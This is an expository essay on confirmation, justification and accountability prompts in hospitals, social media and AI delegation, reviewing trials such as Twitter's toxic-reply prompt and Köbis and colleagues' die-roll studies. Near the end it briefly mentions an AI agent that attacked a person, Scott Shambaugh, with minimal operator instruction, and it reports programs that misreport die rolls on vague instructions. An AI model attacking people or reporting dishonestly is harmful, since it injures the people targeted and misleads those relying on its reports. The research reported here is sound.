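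With selective prompts, doctors may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that an order is safe and become less careful in the unflagged sessions, which contain the other 40 percent of errors. Many wrong-patient orders also look normal. A blood test, for example, is unremarkable for almost anyone on a ward, so software has little evidence of a mistake. A universal check may still be the only way to catch these errors.

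### How much of the effect is conscience

The hospital checks seem to work by giving clinicians information, or by making them use information already on the screen. They display names, birth dates and initials, but not what might happen to a patient who gets the wrong drug. The software does the comparison, so a doctor who retypes the intended patient's initials will discover a mismatch even if he doesn't care about either patient.

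Confirming a patient's identity might also make clinicians feel more responsible for the order. But clinicians confirm the identity whether they click or retype, and clicking prevented less than half as many events as retyping. If a sense of responsibility explained most of the benefit, the gap should have been smaller. However, retyping is more deliberate, so it could also produce a stronger sense of responsibility, and the trial didn't measure how clinicians felt. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same box and adding a line to one group's box that names the clinician as responsible for the order.

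If the Hawaii officer's account is true, caring more about the people of Hawaii would only have made him click yes faster. At Citibank, more diligence might have led someone to look up how the three fields worked, but each person knew that others were checking. Cummings's worry about shared responsibility applies here, since three approvers can each feel less responsible than one would alone. But Furman's ruling concerns who owned the money and doesn't show whether anyone at the bank was less careful because responsibility was shared.

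An identity check that requires typing the recipient's name can't stop someone from sending abuse to an ex-partner, because they already know the name. A delay might still help by giving an angry person a few seconds to change their mind.

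## Prompts shown before a hurtful message is posted

Several social networks interrupt people who are about to post an insult and ask them to reconsider. A classifier, which is software trained on messages that people labeled as offensive or harmless, scores each draft. If the score passes a threshold, a prompt appears, and the writer can post the message anyway, edit it or delete it.

These prompts add confirmation friction, but only when the software detects a message that may be hurtful. They may help by giving an angry writer time to cool down, or by letting the writer know that the words sound harsher than intended.

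### The Twitter experiment

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week test of such a prompt on Twitter (now X), from February 26 to April 8, 2021. The first time a user wrote a reply in English that scored above the threshold, the software randomly assigned them to a group that saw prompts (109,501 users) or a control group that did not (109,551 users) for the rest of the experiment. The prompt displayed the user's draft and asked whether they wanted to review it before posting. Nobody saw it more than twice a day.

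| Average per user | Control group | Prompt group |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 |
| All replies sent | 198.79 | 201.47 |
| Tweets deleted after posting | 17.96 | 18.02 |

Offensive replies fell by 6.4 percent, a drop too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

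Users sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. Annotators judged about a third of the revised replies to be inoffensive. About one prompted reply in six was therefore cancelled or made inoffensive, which was enough to lower the total.

The total fell by only 6.4 percent because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Users in the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies each but wrote only 2.06 that qualified for a prompt, partly because of the daily limit. Users in the prompt group wrote 1.94 qualifying replies each, 0.12 fewer. If one in six of those disappeared or became harmless, that would remove another 0.32. Together, the reductions come to 0.44 per user, close to the measured difference of 0.40.

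Over the six weeks, that difference comes to about 44,000 fewer offensive replies, or one fewer for every five prompts shown. In the New York emergency departments, it took far more boxes to prevent one error, because the box with the forced delay appeared in every ordering session.

The experiment used the same classifier to choose which drafts to interrupt and to count the offensive replies afterwards, which is a weakness because users can fool it. When the researchers read 100 revised replies, 37 had become less offensive, 60 were about as offensive as before and 3 were worse. In 18 of the 100, the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and in 23 had changed nothing of substance. If the classifier missed every disguised word, disguises would account for about a fifth of the measured reduction. Most of the reduction was probably real, since the cancelled replies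 never appeared and human annotators judged the revised ones.

The prompts also seem to have affected what users wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3 percent fewer users in the prompt group wrote a second qualifying reply, and 12.9 percent fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion section gives 20 percent for the fifth, but its table supports the lower figure.) These figures are based on drafts before any editing, so users had either become more polite or learned which words to avoid.

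Users cancelled 11 percent of replies at their first prompt and fewer at each later one. This looks like habituation, although users may instead have started toning down their drafts, so that later prompts appeared on the replies they really wanted to send. Frequent offenders were no harder to influence at first, since users who went on to see five or more prompts also cancelled 11 percent of replies at their first.

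Prompted users also received a slightly smaller share of offensive replies. Of other people's replies to their qualifying tweets, 2.9 percent were offensive, compared with 3.1 percent in the control group (p = 0.02).

Katsaros and colleagues expected users who saw prompts to delete fewer tweets, because they would post fewer they regretted. Deletions didn't fall, but the experiment was unlikely to detect such a change. On average, users in the prompt group cancelled about 0.17 replies and deleted about 18 tweets. Even if they would otherwise have posted and later deleted every cancelled reply, deletions would have fallen by only about 1 percent.

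Nobody asked the recipients how they felt. A reply can hurt as much without its swear word, and one cruel message may do more damage than ten rude ones, so harm could have fallen by more or less than the 6.4 percent drop in offensive replies. Twitter also paid for the research and employed all three authors at the time, though the paper includes some unflattering results, such as the edits that made replies worse.

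Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, describe a similar experiment by OpenWeb, a company that provides comment sections for websites. A prompt that let people rewrite harmful comments led to 12.5 percent more civil comments. This result can't be compared directly with Twitter's, which measured offensive comments rather than civil ones. OpenWeb was also testing its own product. Grüning and Kamin took their examples from a library that includes only designs with public evidence of success, so their review can't show how often such prompts fail.

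### Feelings, rules or just a pause

Twitter compared one prompt with no prompt, so its experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the interruption. Van Royen, Poels and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking before posting?*, tested three reflective messages and a delay alone on 321 adolescents aged 15 and 16. The teenagers' intention to harass someone on a social network fell after each message, but it also fell after the delay alone. The study measured stated intentions, though, and a teenager who answers the same question twice may give a more respectable answer the second time.

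*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of empathetic and neutral wording. Couples argued by text for up to 16 minutes per session. In one session, nothing interrupted them. In the others, an AI model intercepted aggressive messages with a bare reminder, neutral advice on rewording, or advice in a warmer tone with emojis.

Afterwards, 31 people rated how well they had communicated on a scale from 1 to 7. The median was 5.00 without a prompt, 5.29 with the reminder and 5.71 with either kind of advice. Ratings were significantly higher with both kinds of advice than without a prompt, but the reminder made no significant difference. Ratings for the warm and neutral versions did not differ significantly.

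That suggests help with wording matters more than an appeal to feelings, but self-ratings from 31 people are weak evidence. Couples also have reasons to be kind to each other that strangers lack. One participant said, "I didn't think my words were too harsh", until the software pointed it out, so the effect in that case came from new information. Most participants preferred the warm version, but some said they could easily ignore its longer text in a real quarrel.

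Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested more wordings on far more people. They randomly assigned 4,081 Americans to read one of seven messages or none before entering an imitation of Facebook's newsfeed. One message asked people to consider other people's point of view, and another asked them to let their negative emotions cool down. Others appealed to social norms or to the reader's reputation. None of the seven significantly reduced how often people reacted to, commented on or shared harmful posts.

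Participants read the message once, before they had seen anything to be angry about, so this was not quite a test of prompts before posting. The measure also counted an angry objection to a hateful post the same as a decision to share it, so a message could have made people kinder without changing the count.

*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) found that prompts asking people to imagine "followers who always smile when they see your posts" reduced the sharing of disinformation more than existing prompts did. These prompts appealed to compassion, but it is easier to feel compassion for a friendly follower than for the person who has just made you angry. The study also classes them as distractions, so they may have worked by taking people's minds off their anger.

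Reminders of rules have better evidence from real platforms. Grüning and Kamin cite field experiments on Reddit, Nextdoor and Facebook. On Reddit, a note at the top of a science forum made posts more likely to follow the rules and newcomers more willing to post. On Nextdoor, a network for neighbors, showing people the norms as they entered a group reduced the number of comments reported for abuse. Abuse reports are a closer measure of harm than a classifier's score, because they depend on readers objecting to a comment.

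But rule reminders don't always help. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, reminders to stay civil did not further reduce toxicity that was already low. The researchers think enforcing the norm, for example by removing toxic comments, might have made a difference. Grüning and Kamin note that reminders may work only if they make the consequences of breaking the rules clear. If so, people may be responding more to the risk of punishment than to the thought of hurting somebody.

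The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that mentioning the recipient's feelings will work better than a delay or a reminder of the rule. A proper test would randomly assign people who have just written an offensive draft to see a blank screen, the rule they are about to break, or a sentence about the person who will read it, each for the same length of time. Researchers could then count how often recipients block or report the sender.

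### When the classifier is wrong

Before the experiment, Katsaros and colleagues had five annotators label each of 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt. In 95 percent of cases, most annotators agreed that the reply was toxic. This check did not measure how many offensive replies the classifier missed.

Even if only one prompt in 20 is a false alarm, some groups may get far more than their share. A word such as "queer" can be a slur from a stranger but a friendly label among the people it describes. A phrase that is ordinary in one dialect can sound hostile to someone who doesn't speak it. Suppose a tenth of all prompted messages come from people whose language the classifier often misreads. If they receive all the false alarms, half of their prompts are wrong, even though the overall rate is 5 percent.

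The annotators may not have noticed such mistakes because, although they saw the reply and the tweet it answered, they didn't know the two people. An annotator unfamiliar with a dialect may also misread it the same way as a classifier that learned from similar labels. Twitter used equal numbers of male and female annotators. A better check would also recruit people who speak the dialects and report the false alarms for each group.

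A mistaken prompt does less harm than a mistaken deletion, because the user can still send the message. But someone who often gets mistaken prompts learns that the platform treats their normal speech as offensive, and may start to say less. The number of replies on Twitter stayed steady, but a small group could still have replied less. Katsaros and colleagues also point out that people defending themselves against abuse may find the prompt unjustified.

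*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a Reddit experiment in which chatbots talk to people who have posted toxic comments, reduces false alarms by inviting people only if their community's moderators removed the comment and a classifier also rated it as toxic. A prompt shown before posting can't use the first check, because moderators haven't reviewed the message yet. Its designers can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but they will then miss more hurtful messages.

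### What happened to the prompts

Instagram began showing warnings about hurtful comments in July 2019. Its owner, Meta, says Instagram later added a stricter warning for people who repeatedly try to post such comments. By 2021, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok had also adopted similar prompts, but Katsaros and colleagues noted that none had published detailed results.

Recent tests suggest Instagram's version often doesn't appear. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), researchers sent abusive comments between test accounts and could not trigger the comment warning, even with an example from Meta's announcement. They also failed to trigger a similar prompt for private messages. Warnings about captions did not appear in March 2025 but did in July, when the testers could avoid them by misspelling one word and replacing another with a Spanish insult. Fairplay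 campaigns for stricter regulation of social media, but others could easily repeat these tests.

A larger audit in 2026 had a similar result. According to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026), researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Northeastern University reports that only 35 of the 86 features worked and that the researchers could not trigger nine of them. One of the nine was Instagram's prompt to reconsider a comment, which did not appear when one teen account bullied another.

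Instagram told reporters that the prompt is not designed to appear when the two users follow each other, according to Egypt Independent. This exception should prevent many false alarms, since friends sometimes insult each other in fun. But classmates often follow each other too, so a teenager could bully one without seeing the prompt.

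## Making people justify or sign for their choices

Accountability prompts usually add an audience, such as a manager or auditor who can read the user's reasons, whereas a prompt that asks a teenager to reconsider an insult is private. Having to justify themselves made students more accurate in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator but had no measurable effect on professional pilots.

### When having to answer for a choice improves it

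Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The effect depends largely on whether people know what their audience thinks. A loan officer whose boss distrusts restaurants can reject every restaurant and never have to defend a decision. An officer who doesn't know the boss's opinion has to prepare for objections from both sides, and may notice a weakness in the application while doing so.

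People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Telling the loan officer about the review before they read the application can affect the decision, but telling them a week after they approve the loan mostly leads them to find better justifications for it.

What the audience judges also matters. Under process accountability, people expect to explain how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. Most researchers in the field favor judging the process, partly because people judged on results may keep investing in a failing project, hoping it will recover. But a manager who checks only the process may reward neat paperwork rather than good decisions.

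According to Lerner and Tetlock, people think hardest when they learn in advance that they will have to justify their choices to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask.

Even when having to justify a choice makes people think more, the extra thought corrects only mistakes that come from too little thought. In one experiment, people predicted students' grades from a useful fact, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made predictions less sensitive to the useful fact, and this effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their answers, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

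After US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of September 11 and wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, critics called for more accountability. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns that accountability is "no panacea" and recommends testing any new scheme in controlled field trials. An analyst who expects to be punished for missing an attack can avoid punishment by issuing more warnings, without getting better at judging threats.

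### Justifying an antibiotic

The best-known field trial of a justification prompt concerns antibiotics for illnesses they don't help, such as flu and acute bronchitis. Daniella Meeker and colleagues published it in 2016. It ran for 18 months and involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All of them received education about prescribing guidelines, and the researchers randomly assigned practices to none, one or more of three additions:

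- Suggested alternatives: the electronic record offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: the clinician had to type a reason for the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record said "No justification given".
- Peer comparison: a monthly email compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers.

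| Practices | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Change compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points, not significant |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points |

A seven-point reduction is about one fewer unnecessary prescription for every 14 visits. The control group's rate fell by 11 points without any of the additions, so a clinic that introduced the prompt and only compared its own rates before and after would have credited the prompt with an 18-point drop.

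The prompt told clinicians that guidelines didn't support the antibiotic, so it may have worked partly by informing them. However, all the clinicians had been taught about the guidelines, and a different prompt, which suggested other treatments, had no significant effect. This suggests that the effort of writing a reason, or the prospect of someone reading it, made the difference. The evidence is weak, though, because the estimates for the two kinds of prompt differ by only two points.

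When the trial ended, the researchers removed the prompts and emails and followed prescribing for another 12 months and 7,489 visits. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent, while the control rate kept falling, from 14.2 to 11.8 percent. These starting figures differ slightly from those at the end of the trial. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The rate in the peer comparison group rose less, from 4.8 to 6.3 percent, and remained significantly below the control rate.

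This fits Lerner and Tetlock's account. Clinicians knew what the prompt's audience would think, because the guideline was on record. In that situation, people can conform without being convinced. Once nobody asked for a reason, many apparently went back to their earlier habits. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed the missing prompts, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image.

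Conformity is a good result if the guideline is right and the hospital is willing to leave the prompt on. But the follow-up gives no reason to expect that a few months of prompts will train staff to follow the guideline without them.

### Other trials of justification prompts

Results elsewhere are less consistent. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same three additions, found that none had a significant effect on prescribing for illnesses that never call for antibiotics. The overall prescribing rate for those illnesses fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, which left little room to detect an effect from any one addition. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a systematic review, found mixed results for prompts in general, but prompts that required a justification did better than those that suggested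 alternatives.

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tested prompts about three kinds of unnecessary care among 371 clinicians at 60 practices near Chicago. Two prompts covered prostate cancer blood tests for men aged 76 and over and urine tests done without a specific reason for women aged 65 and over. Clinicians who ordered either test anyway had to give a reason, which appeared in the record under the heading "Testing Justification". The third prompt, about overly aggressive diabetes treatment, did not require a reason.

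After 18 months, the prompts had reduced prostate tests by 8.7 per 100 patients a year and urine tests by 5.5, compared with education alone. Diabetes overtreatment fell by only 1.4. The justifications may not explain the difference, because all three prompts also described harms and professional norms, and skipping a test is easier than changing a drug that a patient has taken for years.

Clinics in the prompt group did more prostate testing to begin with, partly because of an error in the randomization, so regression to the mean would have made the prompts look effective. It can't explain the whole result, because it shouldn't reverse the gap between the groups. The prompt group fell from 32.0 tests per 100 patients to 28.5, while the control group rose from 28.2 to 32.4.

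The result for urine tests is less convincing. The prompt group started higher, at 33.7 against 27.3, and the two groups finished almost level, at 24.2 and 24.9. Persell and colleagues adjusted for clinics' earlier rates, but this may not have fully corrected for the difference. They also counted a urine test as unnecessary if the record contained no code for a relevant symptom, so a clinician could improve the figures by recording symptoms more thoroughly, without ordering fewer tests.

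Emergency care for urinary infections did not increase. But among diabetes patients whose treatment had been too aggressive, about one more patient in 200 had poorly controlled blood sugar, so prompting people to follow a guideline can sometimes make them overcorrect.

Justifying a choice takes longer than clicking, so hospitals have good reason to ask for justifications selectively. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a trial protocol from May 2026, restricts them to cases where a machine-learning model has flagged the patient as at elevated risk of an opioid overdose. Even then, the prompt appears only when the clinician does something risky, such as starting a new opioid or combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine sedative.

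### Signing at the top of the form

Asking for a signature is an old and simple way to prompt accountability. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that moving the signature from its usual place at the end of a form to the top could make people more honest. They argued that signing first would bring ethics to mind before people had a chance to lie.

The evidence came from two small laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. The customers reported their own odometer readings and had a reason to understate how far they drove. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving 26,098 miles since their last report, compared with 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom.

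The idea spread quickly because it seemed to cost nothing. By 2020, 345 peer-reviewed publications had cited the paper, and governments were trying to apply it. One local government spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move the signature.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new studies with 5,794 participants in total. Its co-authors included all five of the original researchers. Participants rolled dice, unscrambled words or solved number puzzles, and could earn more by exaggerating their results. None of the studies found that signing first reduced cheating.

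The sixth study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. It was large enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the 2012 experiment had reported about one standard deviation. Kristal and colleagues advised practitioners to stop using the technique.

Kristal and colleagues also reexamined the insurance data. Before the experiment began, customers assigned to sign at the bottom had about 15,000 more miles on their odometers than those assigned to sign at the top. That gap is six times as large as the supposed effect of the signature, and it would be very unlikely to arise by chance among so many randomly assigned customers. The researchers suggested that the randomization had failed or had never taken place.

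Kristal and colleagues had put the insurance data online, and in August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three researchers who check published findings, presented evidence of fraud in it. For example, the reported mileages were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 and stopped abruptly there, unlike the distances people actually drive. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on September 13, 2021, according to a note by Mazar on Many Co-Authors (2023). Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later challenged the data from the first laboratory experiment too.

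According to BuzzFeed News, the three bloggers complained that the fake data had taken far too long to find. It took nine years, but only about 17 months of that came after the data became public. Letting strangers inspect the data was itself a form of accountability, and it exposed a problem that signatures had not.

The failed replications show that it doesn't matter where the signature goes, but they provide much less evidence about whether asking for one helps at all. Kristal and colleagues found no difference between signing and not signing in their dice study, though they stress that this is too little evidence to judge honesty statements in general.

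### Twenty-one oaths

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) later tested such statements in a much larger experiment, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in the United States and Britain for an online game in which players could keep more money by evading tax. Participants saw one of 21 oaths or none before they played. A group of 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected the oaths.

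Ten of the 21 significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 had no clear effect. With fewer than 1,000 people per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points, so some of those 11 may help a little.

IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* describes the project, which aimed to find out which kinds of oath work and why. Oaths tended to work better when they spelled out what honest behavior meant in the situation, such as reporting one's income truthfully, than when they appealed to integrity in general. Bandura's account of moral disengagement suggests a reason. Someone who has promised to be a good person can still decide that a little tax evasion is harmless, but that is harder after promising specifically not to evade tax.

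Neither experts nor laypeople could reliably predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better, according to the Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary*. A company that writes its own oath should therefore test several versions instead of relying on intuition.

The game is an easy setting for an oath to work in, because people read the oath only once, moments before a small temptation. A declaration could lose much of its benefit once employees get used to clicking through it on every expense claim.

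### An audience or a moment's reflection

The oath and the antibiotic prompt both make people stop and put their name to something. But the people in the tax game were strangers playing online, and no colleague or boss would learn what they did. If an oath made them more honest, it probably did so by reminding them of their own standards. With the antibiotic prompt, someone else could also read the clinician's justification, and would see "No justification given" if the clinician left it blank.

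Private prompts and explanations to an audience fail in different ways. A private prompt does not restrain people who are comfortable with what they are doing. A drone pilot who boasts about killing civilians could easily sign a statement that he had considered the consequences. Having to explain a strike to other people can restrain him if they disapprove, but if his commanders approve, explaining it to them could encourage him.

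People also have more reason to write what looks good when others will read it than when they are reflecting in private. A clinician might type "patient at high risk" because nobody will question it, or order a test mainly to have something to put in the justification box.

We can't tell from Meeker's trial how much of the prompt's effect came from knowing that colleagues could read the answer, because the clinicians also had to stop and type. Researchers could test this by giving all clinicians the same text box and telling only half of them that colleagues will be able to read what they write. If both groups prescribed equally few antibiotics, the hospital could keep the notes private and avoid most of the defensive writing.

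Optional comments are weaker than required justifications or signatures. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts at NYU Langone Health in New York that urged clinicians to reduce diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 and over. Clinicians could add a comment when they acknowledged an alert, but didn't have to. The alerts appeared 66,634 times and drew 764 comments, about one for every 87 alerts. A randomized trial of the alerts and several related tools found no significant effect on treatment. Compulsory comments might not have worked either, since the clinicians often disagreed with the advice itself.

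### Blame without power

A more basic objection to accountability prompts is that they can make someone answer for a decision that was not really theirs. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names such a person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. It argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

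One of her cases is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit the woman as she walked her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly. The car, a Volvo, had its own safety features that might have braked in time, but they were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

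The safety driver had been looking down, possibly at a phone. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish argues that Uber had given the driver a job that people are known to do badly, which is to watch a machine that almost never needs help and then react within seconds. She doesn't claim that the driver did nothing wrong. The engineers and managers who chose that arrangement had at least as much control over the outcome, but they were not in the video of the crash.

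The moral crumple zone is close to the reverse of Cummings's moral buffer. A buffer lets people avoid responsibility for something they did control, while a crumple zone gives them responsibility for something they didn't. A designer who tries to remove the first can create the second. In 2015, for instance, Tesla proposed that drivers should approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. A driver who checks the mirror before approving makes the maneuver safer. A driver who has learned to trust the car and flicks the lever by habit adds nothing except a record of consent. (A person who approves an AI agent's action may be in the same position.)

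Whether a prompt is fair therefore depends on what the user could have done instead. The antibiotic prompt is reasonably fair because the "wrong" choice was the clinician's own. The clinician had examined the patient, knew the guideline and could decline to prescribe, even if a patient who wanted antibiotics made that unpleasant.

The diabetes alerts in New York often reached clinicians who were not the ones making the decision. In 125 comments, clinicians wrote that someone else, such as the patient's regular doctor or a diabetes specialist, was managing the disease. In 69 others, they wrote that the patient had resisted the change. One clinician noted that a patient had heard about the guidelines, clearly understood them and wanted to keep taking the drug. If the hospital had made these clinicians sign and counted how often they ignored the advice, it would have blamed many of them for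 other people's decisions.

Defenders of accountability prompts can point to the same comments. The hospital knows about these problems only because its clinicians had somewhere to write them down. A signature proves that somebody agreed, so it mostly helps to assign blame. A written reason can also defend its writer, by recording what they didn't know or weren't allowed to change, and can show the designer what to fix. For example, if clinicians report in 125 comments that the alert reached the wrong doctor, the designer should change who receives it.

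A record made at the time of a choice is especially useful if an investigation follows. Elish finds that crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicized accident, while the press is looking for someone to blame. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press didn't learn of the accidents until nearly two years after the first one. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame.

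However, recorded reasons give a distorted picture if some groups are underrepresented in them. In New York, the odds of a comment were about 80 percent lower for patients from socially vulnerable areas, and female clinicians commented somewhat less often than male ones. A hospital that used these comments to correct its alerts would learn less about patients from those areas, who may have had the most trouble following the advice.

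Somebody also has to read the reasons and have the authority to act on them. Viswanadham and colleagues studied comments from December 2016 to July 2023. Throughout that period, clinicians kept explaining why the alert was wrong, but the hospital left the alert's wording and the rules that triggered it essentially unchanged.

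## How people instruct an AI, and how honestly

Someone who hands a task to an AI agent can get a harmful result without ever stating it, whereas a clinician who has to type a reason for an antibiotic has at least decided to prescribe it. For example, the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh wrote "you respond, dont ask me" and left the rest to the software. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are more honest when an interface makes them spell out what they want.

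### Reporting a die roll through a machine

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same ten numbers, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. People with a program instructed it in one of three ways:

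- Rules: they entered the number to report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Training data: they picked one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six.
- Goal: they set a dial with seven notches, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second study with 801 people was the same, except that those offered a program could still report the rolls themselves. About half used the program, whichever interface it had. For the second study's program groups, the table counts only the people who used the program.

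| Who reported, and how | Share honest | Confidence interval, first study | Confidence interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | about 95% | 90–98% (152 people) | 93–99% (205 people) |
| Program, given rules | about 75% | 67–81% (142 people) | 67–84% (104 people) |
| Program, given training data | about 50% | 43–60% (150 people) | 37–58% (103 people) |
| Program, given a goal | 12–16% | 8–19% (153 people) | 10–25% (99 people) |

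To cheat with rules, a participant had to enter an instruction such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". The dial produced the same false reports without requiring participants to spell one out. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, the economist Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the research, said that lying damages people's self-image, and that the damage may be smaller when they only nudge someone else toward a lie. If so, using the dial is like leaving the button unclicked in Dana's experiment, which let people take an extra dollar without learning whether it cost their partner anything.

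Honesty fell when people wrote rules for the AI, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps people find it easier to set a dishonest rule once, before seeing any die rolls, than to look at a 1 and report a 6.

### Is it the vagueness or the wording?

The way the researchers counted honesty probably makes the dial look worse than it is. Only the lowest of its seven notches counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been "honest" 14 percent of the time, about the rate the studies found. Someone choosing at random among the three sets of training data would have been honest one time in three. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead, so the dial did increase cheating, but the percentages don't reliably show by how much.

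In a follow-up, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) kept the dial but tested new labels and a preview table. Half of the 788 participants saw the original labels, and the others saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Half of each group also got the table, showing ten example rolls and what the program would report at the chosen setting. They could try as many settings as they liked before deciding.

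The preview did not significantly change the average setting, which was 4.28 out of 7 with it and 4.09 without it. Participants who had the preview still cheated, even though they understood what the program would do. They paid attention to the table, looking at 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for people without it, and they predicted their earnings more accurately.

Changing the labels did reduce cheating. The share who chose full honesty rose from 11 to 30 percent, and the share who chose maximum cheating fell from 31 to 20 percent. Participants earned an average of 51 pence with the original labels and 46 with the moral ones, so the dishonest part of the bonus fell from 16 pence to 11. (Random settings would have earned about 48.)

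These results suggest that the dial tempted people more because they didn't have to call it cheating than because they didn't know what it would do. They also show the limits of a consequence preview, since a preview can prevent a mistake but these participants weren't making one.

Even with the word "cheating" on the dial, honesty stayed far below the 75 percent that Köbis and colleagues found with rules. Writing rules takes more effort than turning a dial, and it has no equivalent of the middle setting that a fifth of Engelmann's participants chose. Either difference could matter as much as the explicit wording. Researchers could isolate the effect of the wording by letting everyone use the dial and then asking half of them to confirm a sentence such as "When I roll a 1, report a 6", while the others confirm an equally long sentence about the bonus. An independent team should run the experiment,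 since two researchers worked on both earlier studies.

### Instructions in plain language

Most people instruct today's AI systems by typing, so Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write one instruction for a chatbot and one for another person. The participants said that about 25 percent of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the person.

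Surprisingly, people did not use the text box the way they used the dial, even though it also allows vague instructions. One reason may be that the box has no ready-made "maximize profit" option, so people have to find their own indirect way to ask for a lie. The researchers had also shown participants videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting, which may have made it harder for them to pretend they hadn't thought about honesty.

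Some people still gave vague instructions. One told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent readers classed 25 percent of the instructions as requests for partial cheating, while the writers classed only 10 percent that way. Either the readers were too suspicious, or some writers hinted at cheating and didn't admit it.

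The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. They knew that 35 percent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross and that they would keep the rest of their earnings. The 695 people in the analysis intended a chatbot to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent. The difference is statistically significant but small, so giving the job to a machine rather than a person seems to matter less than how the interface lets people describe the job.

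Even an explicit instruction may not convey what its writer means. Köbis and colleagues excluded another 257 people whose instructions made no sense for the task, such as a request that the agent change the tax rate. Most of these people had misunderstood the task.

People can also get an agent to cheat for them without giving any instruction, by choosing a dishonest one. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing how various agents had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. A marketplace that ranks AI agents by earnings could have the same effect, since a buyer could pick the top earner without asking how it made the money.

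### Agents that do as they are told

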